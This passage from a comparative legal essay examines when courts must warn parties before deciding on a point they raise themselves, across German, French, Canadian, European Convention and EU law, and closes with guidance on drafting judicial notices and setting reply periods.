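A lower court's judgment can create a similar expectation, because it shows both sides which points counted and the winner then defends the reasons that succeeded. German courts therefore allow the winner to rely on the appeal court to give timely notice if it intends to depart from the lower court on a decisive point and its different view may call for further facts. The Bavarian claimant could not rely on this protection because it had lost in the first court, and its lawyer already knew the relevant facts.

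### What the statute adds in civil cases

Section 139(2), reproduced in German in a worksheet from Humboldt University in Berlin, covers points that a party has evidently overlooked or thought insignificant. The court may rely on such a point only after drawing attention to it and giving an opportunity to comment. The provision's second sentence applies the same rule to a point that the court judges differently from both parties.

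Section 139(2) differs from the constitutional test under Article 103(1) mainly in that the court must consider what the actual party knows, rather than what a conscientious and informed party would know. Suppose the pleadings plainly show that a claimant's lawyer overlooked an elementary statutory deadline. The judge could rely on the deadline without breaching the constitution, because an informed lawyer would have expected the court to check it. But the judge must still give notice under section 139(2), because this lawyer overlooked it.

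The second sentence covers points on which the parties agree with each other and the court disagrees with both. If both sides treat a contract as a sale and the court considers it a lease, neither has overlooked the question of classification, but because they agree on the answer, nobody has argued for the court's view. The Constitutional Court expects parties to allow for every tenable view, but people seldom prepare for one that their opponent also rejects.

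Since 2002, the statute has covered points of fact as well as points of law. An older version, in force from 1977, mentioned only points of law. A German civil judge who finds a decisive document in the file that a party has evidently overlooked must therefore mention it. The last paragraph of France's Article 16 does not cover this case.

Points that affect only an ancillary claim, typically one for interest or costs, are an exception. For example, a judge can award a debt in full but start the interest three months later than the claimant asked, under a rule nobody mentioned, without first writing to the parties. This spares courts much correspondence over small sums, but the exception depends on the type of claim, not its value, and interest on a large debt over many years can exceed the whole amount at stake in a minor case. Article 103(1) has no such exception, so a party could still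 object to an ancillary ruling that nobody could have foreseen.

Not every breach of section 139(2) violates the constitution, and the distinction affects what a party can do afterwards because the Constitutional Court does not supervise ordinary civil procedure. The same failure can, however, breach both section 139(2) and Article 103(1). In *Verletzung des Rechtlichen Gehörs durch Überraschungsentscheidung des Berufungsgerichts im Bauprozess* (2021), a construction dispute, the BGH applied the two provisions together. It found that the Thuringian appeal court had taken the defendants by surprise, and quashed its judgment so far as it allowed the claim for more than 67,956.16 euros. The Federal Constitutional Court addressed what a court must do to cure a breach in *Teilweise stattgebender Kammerbeschluss* (2026), a case about diesel emissions.

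### One house under French and German law

The two national triggers can be compared on the facts of a land sale in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern that the BGH (2026) considered in June 2026. The seller had bought the land in 1992 with a main house from about 1750 and a ruined shed. He replaced the shed with a second dwelling, which had no building permit and stood partly on the neighbour's land. In March 2021 he sold the property under a contract that excluded liability for physical defects but guaranteed that no third party had rights over it.

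In July 2021 the district authority told the buyers it would ban anyone from living in the second building, though it never did. In November 2023 they rescinded the contract because the seller had fraudulently concealed the missing permit, and in March 2024 they rescinded again because work on the main house also had no permit. The regional court in Stralsund ruled for the buyers.

The appeal court in Rostock reached the same result on different grounds. It held that the first rescission came too late, because the law allows one year from discovery of the fraud, and that the buyers had not proved fraud over the main house. But it reinterpreted their letter of November 2023 as a withdrawal from the contract and held that the encroachment on the neighbour's land justified the withdrawal. The Stralsund court had not dealt with the encroachment.

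The Rostock court had given the notice that German law requires before a court dismisses an appeal without an oral hearing. According to the BGH, such notice protects the appellant's right to be heard. The BGH still quashed the decision, because withdrawal brings different rules on compensation for the use and lost value of the property, and the seller should have had an oral hearing to add to his case on those rules. The appeal court had also misjudged the encroachment, which can only be a physical defect, and the contract excluded liability for physical defects.

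If the Rostock court had given no notice, French and German law would agree that the seller should have been heard on the encroachment. A French court would have had to invite comments under Article 16 because it was raising a ground of law of its own motion. In Germany, the first judgment had given the seller no assurance, but he had been defending himself against an allegation of fraud about permits, and nothing in its reasoning indicated that he might lose over a boundary. He would have a strong argument under Article 103(1) and a stronger one under section 139(2).

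The one-year deadline is a closer case. A court might dismiss the buyers' claim solely because they rescinded too late, when nobody has mentioned the deadline. If French law lets the judge raise it, which it would not do for an ordinary limitation period, the judge must invite comments, however plain the dates are. Under the German constitution the judge could probably decide at once, because an informed party who rescinds for fraud knows that time is limited. But section 139(2) would require notice if the buyers had evidently overlooked the deadline, so a German civil court should normally invite comments too.

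German and French law lead to different results if the file shows that the buyers were aware of the problem, for example because their pleadings explained why they had waited so long or the seller had remarked on the delay. A German judge could conclude that the buyers had neither overlooked the point nor thought it unimportant, and decide without notice. In France, a remark about delay is not necessarily a ground, so the safe course would be to write to both sides. A French judge could decide without notice only if the parties had actually put the lateness of the rescission into the debate.

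Both sides in the real case also assumed that a two-year limitation period applied to claims over the encroachment. The BGH held that the period was at least five years from the handover of the property, because the defect concerned a building. The second sentence of section 139(2) exists for this kind of shared assumption. It is not obvious whether a French judge who corrected the length of a period the parties had already discussed would be raising a new ground.

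German law can even be stricter than French law. In the Hamm case the expert's findings were already before the parties, so a French court that rejected them would probably not have raised a new ground. The German court breached the right to be heard because it had disappointed a reasonable expectation. The French rule depends on the court raising something new, so it does not cover surprises that arise when a court weighs familiar material in an unexpected way.

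The widest gap is between the French and German administrative courts. On the facts of the Bavarian case, a French administrative court would ordinarily have had to inform the parties under Article R. 611-7 before rejecting the application on a ground it had raised itself, unless it could use a summary order. The Bavarian court only had to find that the claimant's lawyer should have been ready for that ground.

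### The Canadian definition of a new issue

Canadian law draws the line in a third way, based on how the parties have framed the appeal. This approach comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *R. v. Mian (M.H.)* (2014). The officer leading a homicide investigation had asked patrol officers to stop Mohammad Hassan Mian's car and find their own grounds for searching it, so as not to reveal the surveillance. They found a large amount of cocaine under the passenger seat. The police took 22 minutes to tell Mian why they had stopped and arrested him, and a few minutes more to inform him of his right to a lawyer. The trial judge found that these delays breached his rights, excluded the evidence and acquitted him.

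The prosecution appealed only on the breaches and the exclusion of evidence. The Alberta Court of Appeal also noticed that defence counsel had asked one police witness about the truthfulness of another, which the rules of evidence do not allow, and that the prosecution had not objected at trial. The court asked for submissions on the questioning, decided that it had affected the trial judge's reasoning, and ordered a new trial.

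The Supreme Court restored the acquittal. It defined a new issue as one that the parties did not raise, that cannot reasonably be said to stem from the issues as they framed them, and that therefore requires notice so that they can make informed submissions. Double Aspect's *Raising Issues* (2014), a blog post on the judgment, also quotes the court's statement that a genuinely new issue is legally and factually distinct from the grounds of appeal and supplies a new basis for finding an error in the decision below. Issues in the background of an appeal are usually not new, and judges may ask questions at the hearing as long as they do not raise a new basis for finding an error.

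Under this definition, the encroachment in the house case would be a new issue in substance, because it rests on different facts and a different legal basis from the concealed permits. The one-year deadline for rescission would probably not be new if the appeal was about whether the buyers had validly rescinded, because it stems from that question. The Canadian definition does not fit the case perfectly, however, because it concerns new reasons for finding the lower court wrong, and the Rostock court used the encroachment to uphold the result.

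According to the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Chapter 3. New issues*, the Refugee Appeal Division may raise issues on its own initiative, and when it decides a case on a basis that the first tribunal did not address, the Federal Court treats this as a matter of procedural fairness. Canadian judges have disagreed about whether the division must first find an error in the original decision.

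The Alberta court had consulted the parties, but it should not have raised the new issue, because the error would not realistically have changed the result. An appeal court may raise a new issue only in rare cases, when there is good reason to believe that an error would have changed the result and that staying silent would therefore risk an injustice. Canadian Lawyer (2014) quotes the Court's warning that judges "cannot be seen to go in search of a wrong to right". In this respect *Mian* is closer to the American principle of party presentation than to either European rule, although the Canadian court left appeal judges some discretion.

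The Supreme Court also said that, when courts have that discretion, their notice must give the parties enough information to respond without suggesting that the judges have made up their minds. Courts should generally allow written submissions if a party asks for them. The Supreme Court rejected the proposal that judges who raise a new issue should withdraw from the case.

### Certainty, economy and parties without lawyers

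Under the foreseeability test, courts do not have to write to the parties about points that every competent lawyer already knows. The test also gives lawyers a reason to prepare thoroughly, since they cannot count on a warning about an obvious weakness.

But judges find it hard to decide what someone else should have foreseen once they know the answer. In the Bavarian case, the same panel that had omitted the notice also ruled on whether its point had been obvious. The judges needed a detailed account of letters, filings and parallel proceedings to show that it was. A short letter before the first decision would have taken less work. This comparison is a little unfair to the German test, because the many cases in which a court skips the letter and nobody complains leave no such record. But it shows that later disputes take up some of the work that the test saves.

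The Bavarian judges also argued for restraint because legal advice is not a court's task and hints that help only one party would endanger judicial neutrality. This is a sound objection to telling a claimant how to improve a weak case. It is weaker when a court is about to decide against someone on a point it has raised itself and lets both sides comment first. The court is then not advising the claimant what to do, even if a good lawyer may draw useful conclusions from the court's letter.

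The German constitutional test is hardest on people without lawyers, because it holds everyone to the standard of an informed party. A tenant in a local court or a claimant in an administrative court may have to appear without knowing which legal views are tenable, let alone having considered them all. Section 139(2) softens this in civil cases. A layperson will evidently overlook many points that a lawyer would not, so a judge who follows the statute must give such a party more notices.

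Asylum claimants depend more heavily on the constitutional minimum. In VGH München's *erfolgloser Antrag auf Zulassung der Berufung* (2026), a claimant in Bavaria had waived the oral hearing in his own email and later complained of a surprise decision. The judges held that an email was a valid form for the waiver and found no violation of the right to be heard. Claimants who waive the hearing may not realise that they also give up the occasion on which a judge would most naturally mention a new point. The case for the French trigger is strongest in such proceedings, where the claimant is often not the informed party German judges have in mind.

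## What Article 6 of the European Convention requires when a court raises a point itself

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids a court from deciding on a point that the parties did not discuss and that even a diligent party could not have anticipated. This is much closer to the German constitutional rule than to the French one. The Convention sets only a minimum, so a French court that fails to invite comments on an obvious deadline can breach Article 16 of the Code of Civil Procedure without breaching the Convention.

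### Surprise and the diligent party

*Vegotex International S.A. v. Belgium* (2022) gives the leading statement of the test. It is a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights' Grand Chamber, the seventeen-judge formation that hears the Court's most important cases. Judges too must respect the adversarial principle when they dismiss an appeal or decide a case on a ground they raised themselves. The earliest authority the Grand Chamber cited for this rule is *Skondrianos v. Greece* (2003). The decisive factor is whether the court took a party by surprise.

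A breach occurs when the parties did not discuss the point during the proceedings and the point gives the dispute an outcome that even a diligent party could not have anticipated. The French text of this test, for example in the European Court of Human Rights' *Les Authentiks et Supras Auteuil 91 c. France* (2016), uses *tournure* ("turn") where the English uses "outcome". The French word fits better because every litigant can anticipate losing. The women from Varna knew that they might lose their flat, but not that they might lose it through adverse possession.

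Courts must take special care when a dispute takes an unexpected turn, above all on a matter that lies in their own discretion. The Grand Chamber took this rule from *Čepek v. the Czech Republic* (2013). A state environmental fund had sued Mr Čepek for more than 33 million Czech crowns. He lost in the first court but won on appeal because the claim was out of time. The losing side would normally have had to pay his legal costs of almost 3 million crowns. Czech law lets a court refuse costs for special reasons, and the appeal court did so without warning him. It thought that awarding him costs would offend good morals because he had been the legal representative of a company that owed the fund tens of millions, and the fund had recovered very little of this in the company's bankruptcy.

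The European Court of Human Rights found a violation by six votes to one. Although any Czech lawyer could have known that the Czech court had power to refuse costs, Čepek did not have to foresee that his role in the company would be the decisive reason, or that the court would invoke good morals against him when he had not started the case and had won it on an objective ground. Discretionary decisions are much harder to predict than those where a statute fixes the consequences of a fact, because they depend on which circumstances the judge considers important.

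Čepek also had reason to expect an invitation to comment, because the Czech Constitutional Court had held in earlier cases that courts should give one. National law can therefore affect the result under the Convention. A party entitled to an invitation under national law may reasonably take the court's silence to mean that it is not considering anything new. French litigants could rely on Article 16 to make the same argument. The argument is weaker where the point is a routine deadline that any diligent party would have checked.

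The Czech government could not rely on Čepek having later put his arguments to the Constitutional Court, because that court could set aside a decision on costs only in exceptional cases of serious violation. So he never had the chance to persuade a court with full power to decide the question.

### A tax debt and a replaced reason

Vegotex International, a company based in Antwerp, disputed its tax for the 1993 fiscal year. In December 1995 the Belgian authorities assessed the tax at about 299,000 euros and added a 50% surcharge for attempted evasion. Belgian tax debts lapsed after five years unless the period was interrupted, which started a new one. On 24 October 2000, less than four months before the company thought the debt would lapse, the authorities served a demand for payment. The demand stated that its only purpose was to interrupt the period.

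In October 2002 the Belgian Court of Cassation held in another case that such a demand had no effect on a disputed tax debt. That ruling threatened many of the State's claims, since disputed assessments made up more than 40 per cent of the backlog in income tax. In July 2004 parliament responded by passing section 49 of a Miscellaneous Provisions Act, which provided that these demands did interrupt the limitation period. The Court of Cassation later held that judges must apply section 49 retrospectively.

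The Antwerp Court of Appeal found for the State in February 2007, holding that the law had suspended the limitation period for as long as the company disputed the debt. It considered section 49 inapplicable to this demand. Vegotex appealed to the Court of Cassation on suspension alone. Three months later the State brought its own appeal, which dealt only with section 49.

On 17 October 2008 the advocate-general, a law officer who advises the Court of Cassation, proposed a substitution of grounds in written submissions. The court could uphold the result on the basis of section 49 instead of suspension, and Vegotex's only argument would then no longer affect the outcome. The company received the submissions on 5 March 2009, eight days before the hearing. It replied on 9 March that the substitution would leave it no opportunity to challenge the new ground and that the conditions for a substitution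 were not met. It added that applying section 49 would itself breach Article 6, and that it wanted the lower courts to consider this question first. On 13 March, the day of the hearing, the Court of Cassation adopted the advocate-general's proposal and dismissed the appeal without deciding whether the period had been suspended.

Article 6 applied to the case because of the surcharge. Disputes about the tax itself fall outside the article, but a surcharge that aims to deter and punish counts as a criminal charge. In *Vegotex International S.A. v. Belgium* (2020), a seven-judge chamber of the European Court of Human Rights rejected the complaint about the substitution. The Grand Chamber later adopted the chamber's reasoning on the adversarial principle.

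The chamber accepted that Vegotex had no interest in discussing section 49 in its own appeal, because the Antwerp court had already rejected the State's argument about it. But it found that the company was not taken by surprise, for two reasons. The State's appeal was about section 49, so the question was part of the proceedings even though the Court of Cassation had not yet formally joined the two appeals. More importantly, the company had received the advocate-general's submissions and could reply to them or ask for an adjournment.

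The European Court of Human Rights did not examine whether the Court of Cassation had met the Belgian conditions for substituting grounds, because only a failure to inform the parties could raise an issue under the Convention. It also found no breach of equality of arms, since the Court of Cassation had treated Vegotex and the State in the same way. The Grand Chamber accepted that the substitution might have limited Vegotex's access to a court, but considered that it served procedural economy and that the company could still argue against the new ground.

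The Court did agree with Vegotex on one point, that the proceedings had taken too long, at more than thirteen and a half years. Seven judges also thought that the retrospective law had made the trial unfair, but they did not dissent on the substitution of grounds.

### Whether eight days were enough

Vegotex told the Strasbourg court that serious argument about section 49 would have been pointless and impossible in the time it had. It had therefore confined its reply to the procedural objection that the Court of Cassation should not decide the question at all. The Belgian government answered that Vegotex had not mentioned any shortage of time in its reply. Under Article 1107 of the Belgian Judicial Code, the company could have submitted its reply as late as the hearing, or asked at the hearing for an adjournment.

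The Grand Chamber relied on the fact that Vegotex had a chance to obtain more time through an adjournment and did not use it. It did not find that eight days would have been enough without that chance. It is fair to expect a company with a lawyer to ask for more time if it needs it. The advocate-general's proposal was a new way to dispose of Vegotex's appeal, but the legal question behind it was familiar. Vegotex had known for almost sixteen months that the State was relying on section 49, and the Court of Cassation had ruled in the State's favour on the same provision in two other cases in January 2008.

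The reasoning about the delay is less satisfactory. The submissions were more than four months old when the company received them, and the judgment does not explain why. If the company had received them in October, it would have had ample time and no need for an adjournment. The Grand Chamber effectively left it to a party notified late to ask for the time that earlier notice would have given it. It also did not discuss how the Court of Cassation handled such requests in practice, although the code, as the judgment describes it, lets that court set the time limit for the further reply.

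Vegotex's reply was also limited to answering the advocate-general and could not add grounds of appeal. The company maintained that it had no admissible way of debating section 49 before the Court of Cassation. The Grand Chamber did not answer this objection directly. The objection would have been stronger if Vegotex had tried to argue against section 49 and the Court of Cassation had refused to consider its argument.

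Judge Lemmens, who agreed with the majority, pointed out that the company would probably have lost even without the substitution. In September 2011 the Court of Cassation held in other cases that a taxpayer's objection did suspend the limitation period, as the Antwerp court had thought. That makes the result easier to accept, but it was not one of the reasons for finding the procedure fair.

### When a point is already in the debate

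In *Les Authentiks*, the Court expected parties to notice more than it did in *Vegotex*. The applicants were two supporters' associations of the football club Paris Saint-Germain. On 28 February 2010 a fight broke out between some of their members and rival supporters of the same club, and a man died. Two months later the French prime minister dissolved both associations by decree. The law allowed this where members had repeatedly committed violence or damaged property, and the decree against Les Authentiks listed five incidents over ten months.

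The associations asked the Conseil d'État to annul the decrees. They disputed the incidents one by one and argued that the acts of a few members did not justify dissolving a whole association. The Conseil d'État agreed that the file did not support relying on four of the incidents against Les Authentiks, which left only the events of 28 February. One incident could not amount to repeated acts, but an amendment of 2 March 2010 also allowed dissolution for a single particularly serious act, and the Conseil d'État upheld the decree on that basis. It dismissed the second association's challenge in the same terms.

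The interior minister had made this argument, but not prominently. His written defence discussed damage to fences on 9 February, and at the end of that passage he added that the events of 28 February were serious enough on their own to justify the dissolution. He did not use the statutory phrase "act of particular gravity" or explicitly ask for a substitution of grounds. The associations did not answer this sentence in the three replies they filed in late June.

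The European Court of Human Rights found no violation. The authorities had relied on the events of 28 February from the start, so the new ground rested on facts and law already in the debate. The minister had expressly argued that those events were enough, and the associations could have answered him.

This outcome is defensible, because a diligent lawyer reads the whole of the other side's defence. But the public rapporteur, a member of the Conseil d'État who gives an independent opinion on each case, had also missed the request. He recommended annulling the decrees, partly because only one incident was established and the minister had not expressly asked for a substitution. Two days before the hearing, the lawyers learned which way he would advise, which must have reassured them. Les Authentiks argued in Strasbourg that even someone well versed in administrative justice could not have found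 the request in the minister's defence. The Court did not explain why a diligent party should have noticed it when the rapporteur had not.

The change also gave the parties new points to argue. An association accused of a pattern of violence tries to rule out enough incidents that the rest don't form a pattern. If the accusation rests on one grave event, the association needs to show that its members played little part in it or that it was not grave enough. The associations could also have argued about timing, since the provision on single acts became law two days after the fight. The Conseil d'État applied the provision because it regarded dissolution as a measure to protect public order.

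The point had been put forward more clearly than in the Varna case, where the Bulgarian defendants had mentioned their twenty years in the flat but never asked the court to apply adverse possession. The French minister had at least stated the legal conclusion that the one incident was enough, and in *Vegotex* the State had devoted an entire appeal to the point. A party need not anticipate every legal use a court might make of a fact in the file, but is expected to reply once an opponent states the legal consequence.

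Whether a party had a reason to raise the point itself matters less than whether it was told about the point in advance. Neither the women in Varna nor Vegotex had any interest in raising the point, but only the women won in Strasbourg, because nobody had told them before judgment what the Supreme Court was considering. Similarly, in *Clinique des Acacias and Others v. France* (2005), the French Cour de cassation rejected the appeals of several private clinics on a ground it had raised itself, without notifying them. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation, although the Cour de cassation had the power to choose that ground. The European Court contrasted *Vegotex* with both cases and with *Liga Portuguesa de Futebol Profissional v. Portugal* (2016), brought by Portugal's professional football league, as examples of a court taking a party by surprise.

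A supreme court that replaces a lower court's reasons can therefore protect its judgment by giving the parties notice. This may be more than the Convention requires, since a diligent party might have anticipated the ground. But notice is easier to prove than foreseeability. In *Les Authentiks*, the Court examined the exact wording and position of one sentence in a long defence, while in *Vegotex* it relied mainly on a document that the company admitted it had received.

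### Documents the court already knows

The European Court of Human Rights is stricter when a judge relies on evidence that the parties have not seen. *Colloredo Mannsfeld v. the Czech Republic* (2016) concerned furniture, art and other movable property from Opočno Castle. German secret police confiscated it from a member of the applicant's family in 1942 because they considered him an enemy of the Reich. The Czechoslovak State confiscated it again in 1945 because it considered him a German, but an appeal authority reversed that decision in January 1947. Czech restitution law covered only property that the State had taken between 25 February 1948 and 1 January 1990, so the case depended on when the property had finally passed to the State.

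The applicant had already recovered 68 paintings in separate proceedings, and in 2006 a district court ordered the return of another part of the collection. The regional court reversed this in October 2007. It relied on a letter and on a decision of 30 April 1947, which declared the castle State cultural property, to conclude that the State had taken the property before the critical date. At the hearing, the judges had heard the parties' comments on the district court's judgment but had not mentioned the 1947 decision. They said in their own judgment that they knew of it from their official work. The Czech Constitutional Court accepted this because a court did not have to prove facts that were generally known or that it knew from its official work.

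In later proceedings about the rest of the collection, the applicant repeatedly asked to see the decision. The regional court did not produce it and relied instead on a 1957 letter that referred to it.

The Czech government argued that its courts had relied on the facts in the document, not on the document itself, and that the applicant had known those facts long before the end of the proceedings. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 6 because, as in *Krčmář*, the applicant was entitled to comment on the document itself. He also had a substantial argument about its meaning, namely that a decision about the castle did not cover the movable property inside. Even reading the document aloud at the hearing would not have been enough for evidence of this importance.

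The Court held that the parties themselves must judge whether a document calls for their comments. It did not ask whether a diligent party could have anticipated that the judges would use the 1947 decision. The holding applies as much to papers in the judges' own offices as to documents from an archive, because a lawyer can prepare for an argument about a statute but not for one about an unseen document.

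The judgment also contains a broader statement that parties may expect a court to consult them on whether "a specific document or argument" calls for their comments. Read literally, this would bring the Convention close to the French rule and make foreseeability irrelevant for legal arguments as well. But six years later, in *Vegotex*, the Grand Chamber still asked whether a diligent party could have foreseen the argument. It is therefore safest to read the broader statement as describing the duty to consult parties on evidence.

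The European Court of Human Rights dealt with a co-claimant's parallel complaint about the same decision in *Colloredo Mansfeldová* in 2018.

The duty to disclose also covers what other courts write about a case. In *Nideröst-Huber v. Switzerland* (1997), the European Court of Human Rights applied it to observations from the court whose judgment was under appeal. In *Janáček v. the Czech Republic* (2023), it found a violation because the Czech Constitutional Court had not passed on the ordinary courts' written observations, so the applicant could not comment on them. In such cases the deciding court has received material that could influence it and that a party has not seen, although it has not raised a point itself.

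### When a criminal court changes the charge

Article 6 also gives people facing criminal charges the right to be informed in detail of the nature and cause of the accusation, and to have adequate time and facilities to prepare a defence. Both rights apply when a court keeps the facts but changes the offence.

In *Pélissier and Sassi v. France* (1999), two men stood trial for criminal bankruptcy, which covers certain kinds of misconduct in running an insolvent business. The first court acquitted them. On the prosecution's appeal, the court of appeal in Aix-en-Provence convicted them of aiding and abetting criminal bankruptcy instead, an accusation they first learned of from the judgment. The French government argued that aiding and abetting was merely a different degree of participation in the same offence, so the men should have been prepared for it.

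The Grand Chamber disagreed. Aiding and abetting had its own legal elements, which the prosecution had to prove, and the men might plausibly have defended themselves differently against that charge. For example, a person accused of running a company into bankruptcy may reply that someone else was in charge, but that reply does little against a charge of knowingly helping the person in charge, and may even support it. The court of appeal was entitled to reclassify the facts, but it had to give the men a practical and effective opportunity to defend themselves against the new classification.

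This resembles the loan that a civil judge reclassifies as a gift, but a criminal defendant has more protection. The accusation must include the legal classification, so a defendant does not have to work out every offence that the known facts might support. The surcharge in *Vegotex* also counted as a criminal charge, but the Court of Cassation changed only the reason why the State was still in time to collect, not the alleged tax offence.

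### The European Union's rule

The Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the final word on EU law, states the duty more broadly. In *Commission v Ireland* (2009), the European Commission had decided that Ireland, France and Italy gave unlawful state aid to alumina producers by exempting the oil they burned from excise duty. The EU's lower court annulled the decision because the Commission had not given adequate reasons on whether the exemptions counted as existing aid. The lower court had raised that defect itself and had not invited the Commission to comment.

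The Court of Justice set the judgment aside. It held that the EU courts must invite the parties' observations before deciding on a ground they raise themselves, except in particular cases such as those in their rules of procedure. The duty applies even to grounds of public policy, which French law at times exempted. An inadequate statement of reasons is such a ground, and the lower court was right that it could raise it. The Commission could also rely on the duty, although it is a public authority and not a person with human rights.

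The Luxembourg rule applies even if a diligent party should have expected the point, so it is closer to Article 16 of the French code than to the Strasbourg test, though its wording leaves some room for exceptions. The difference matters most in practice when the point is obvious. A company might be unable to complain in Strasbourg that a court checked an elementary condition without warning, but it could still object that an EU court had not invited its comments.

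National judges have the same duty when they apply EU consumer law. Under a 1993 directive, unfair terms in consumer contracts do not bind the consumer. The Court of Justice requires national judges to consider of their own motion whether a term is unfair, because consumers often do not know their rights or find it too costly to assert them. In *Banif Plus Bank* (2013), the Court had to reconcile this requirement with the right to be heard.

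A Hungarian bank lent money to a Mr Csipai, who stopped repaying it. The contract let the bank end the loan early and claim all the remaining instalments, including interest for the period after the loan ended. The first court told both sides that it thought this term was unfair and asked for their views. Csipai replied that the bank was asking for too much, and the court refused to apply the term. The bank appealed, and a court in Budapest asked the Court of Justice whether judges could raise unfairness with the parties in this way.

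A judge who has found a term unfair does not need to wait for the consumer to ask for it to be set aside, but must generally tell both parties and let them argue the question under national procedure. The bank needs this opportunity because the directive on unfair terms does not cover terms that the parties negotiated individually, and the bank may have evidence that they did. The consumer may also need it, because someone who understands that a term is unfair can still choose to be bound by it, and a judge who struck it out without asking would take away that choice.

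*Banif* also addresses the concern that a judge who raises a point for one side stops being neutral. EU law deliberately requires the judge to compensate for the consumer's weaker position, so that help does not depend on which judge hears the case. Hearing the parties cannot make the help neutral, but it keeps the judge from deciding for the consumer on an incomplete understanding of the contract.

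### When the Strasbourg court recasts a complaint

The European Court of Human Rights also raises points itself. In *Vegotex*, it examined of its own motion whether Article 6 applied to the surcharge, because the answer determined its jurisdiction, although the Belgian government had not disputed that it applied. Neither side had argued the question of suspension in Strasbourg, and Judge Lemmens wrote that it was not for the Court to raise it, although he considered it crucial to the case.

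*Grosam v. the Czech Republic* concerned the limits of this power. An early statement of the facts (2013) identifies Jan Grosam as a judicial enforcement officer, an official who carries out court judgments, for example by collecting debts. The disciplinary chamber of the Czech Supreme Administrative Court fined him for professional misconduct, and he then took his case to the Constitutional Court. He later complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the disciplinary proceedings had been unfair and that he had no right of appeal against the fine. He mentioned the composition of the disciplinary chamber only to support his complaint about the lack of an appeal.

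When the Strasbourg court notified the Czech government of the case, it asked on its own initiative whether the disciplinary chamber was an independent and impartial tribunal. Grosam then raised the point in his written observations. In 2022 a chamber of the Court found a violation because the disciplinary chamber's non-judge members lacked sufficient guarantees of independence.

The government had the case referred to the Grand Chamber, which declared the application inadmissible on 1 June 2023. It held that the Chamber had gone beyond the case Grosam had brought. The Court may change the legal classification of a complaint, but it may not decide on facts that the applicant did not complain about. Grosam did not complain of the tribunal's lack of independence until he replied to the Court's question, long after the time limit for a new complaint had passed.

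Neither side had been taken by surprise, since both had received the question and had years to argue it. The chamber's approach can be defended on the usual ground for *iura novit curia*, that bad pleading should not decide a case. The objection is that the Court had in effect suggested a new claim to one party after the deadline for making it. The Grand Chamber's distinction between a new label and a new complaint is sound in principle, but *Grosam* shows how slight the difference can be, since the application already contained the facts about the tribunal's composition and only their purpose had changed.

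## How to give notice and time to reply

A judge who must put a new point to the parties has to tell them what it is, what it rests on and what may depend on it, and then give them enough time to answer. Article 16 of the French code and section 139 of the German one prescribe no wording, so the clarity of the notice depends largely on the judge's drafting.

In a hypothetical French case, an investor bought a bond on her adviser's recommendation and lost 50,000 euros when the issuer failed. The adviser admits that he did not warn her of the risk. She claims the whole loss, arguing that she would have refused the bond if he had warned her. He argues that she would have bought it anyway, so he owes nothing. In the file, the judge finds a record of her earlier investments, which shows that she had received a written risk warning on five occasions and then declined to invest on two of them. The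 judge thinks that the missing warning deprived her of a 40 per cent chance of avoiding the loss, which is worth 0.40 × 50,000 = 20,000 euros.

French rulings used to conflict on whether a judge must consult the parties about loss of chance when neither has mentioned it. The full assembly of the Cour de cassation settled the question in *Assemblée plénière — 27 juin 2025* (2025). On a lawyer's advice, a company had dismissed an employee without releasing him from a clause that barred him from working for competitors, and it later had to pay him for that restriction. The company sued the lawyer for the full amount. The Versailles court of appeal found that the company had lost only the chance to make an informed choice about the clause, and awarded nothing because it had not claimed for a lost chance.

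The Cour de cassation quashed that judgment. A judge may look for a lost chance when the claimant has asked for full compensation, but must then invite the parties to comment. A judge who finds a lost chance may not refuse to compensate it merely because the claimant asked for full compensation. The judge in the investor's case must therefore consult the parties before awarding 20,000 euros, and cannot avoid doing so by dismissing her claim as too large.

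### What to put in the notice

A hurried judge might write:

> The court invites the parties to comment on the assessment of the damage.

The investor would probably reply about the value of the bond and the adviser about interest. Neither would guess that the judge was thinking about how she reacted to earlier warnings. A better notice would read:

> The court invites both parties to comment on whether the claimant lost only a chance of avoiding her loss of 50,000 euros. If it is uncertain whether she would have refused the bond after a proper warning, the court could award her a share of the loss equal to the lost chance, under Article 1231-1 of the Civil Code. Exhibit 14 shows that she declined two of five earlier investments after a written warning. On the present file, this might suggest a chance of about 40 per cent and damages of about 20,000 euros. The court has not decided whether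 this approach is right, what the chance was or how large the loss was. The parties may file observations and evidence by 1 April. Each will receive the other's and may answer by 15 April.

This version gives the legal rule, the document and the possible result. Knowing the possible result helps the parties judge how much work the point deserves. A party who knows that 30,000 euros of her claim depend on one exhibit will look for other evidence about her attitude to risk.

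The judge could instead have asked a neutral question, such as whether the claim should be analysed as a loss of chance. A question is less likely to make the parties think the judge has already decided, and it is usually enough for a short point of law, such as whether a deadline applies. It works less well when the judge has drawn an inference from the evidence, because the parties cannot correct an inference they have not seen. The investor may know, for example, that she declined one of the two earlier investments because she lacked money, not because of the warning.

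The case for including the figure is less clear. The parties and the judge may fixate on 40 per cent. But if the judge leaves it out, the parties may argue at length about whether loss of chance applies and say nothing about the size of the lost chance, which determines the award. Giving the figure and its basis seems better, as long as the judge is willing to change it.

### Delivering and recording it

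The judge should send the same notice to all parties, including the one who seems likely to benefit. The investor might see 20,000 euros as a rescue or as a loss of 30,000, and the adviser might also find that figure welcome or unwelcome.

Raising a point orally at the hearing is quick, and the judge can see at once whether the parties have understood it. A written notice gives them exact words to work from and lets a lawyer consult the client. German law accepts both. Section 139(4), in the text reproduced by Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin, requires courts to give notice as early as possible and to record it in the file. Only the file can prove that the court gave notice, and its contents can be challenged only by proving forgery. A judge who raises a point orally should therefore dictate its substance into the record of the hearing. This is just as sensible in France, where the Cour de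 cassation looked for a trace of the invitation in the judgment on the disability pension.

Early notice also saves work, since the parties can address the point in pleadings they have to write anyway. The *Abschlussbericht Zivilprozess Zukunft*, the final report of a German commission on the reform of civil procedure, recommends that courts take at least one early step to structure a case, such as giving written notice. It also recommends widening the general duties in section 139.

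### How long the parties should have

Article 16, section 139 and Article R. 611-7, which applies in the French administrative courts, do not set a number of days. A fixed statutory period would be predictable and would protect parties from a judge in a hurry, but a period long enough to obtain an expert's report would be needlessly long for a point about the date of a letter. Letting the judge set the period suits more cases, but the judge must then estimate how much work someone else will have to do, and a judge waiting to finish a judgment may underestimate it. A court can reduce that risk by adopting a usual period, such as three weeks, and departing from it when there is a reason to.

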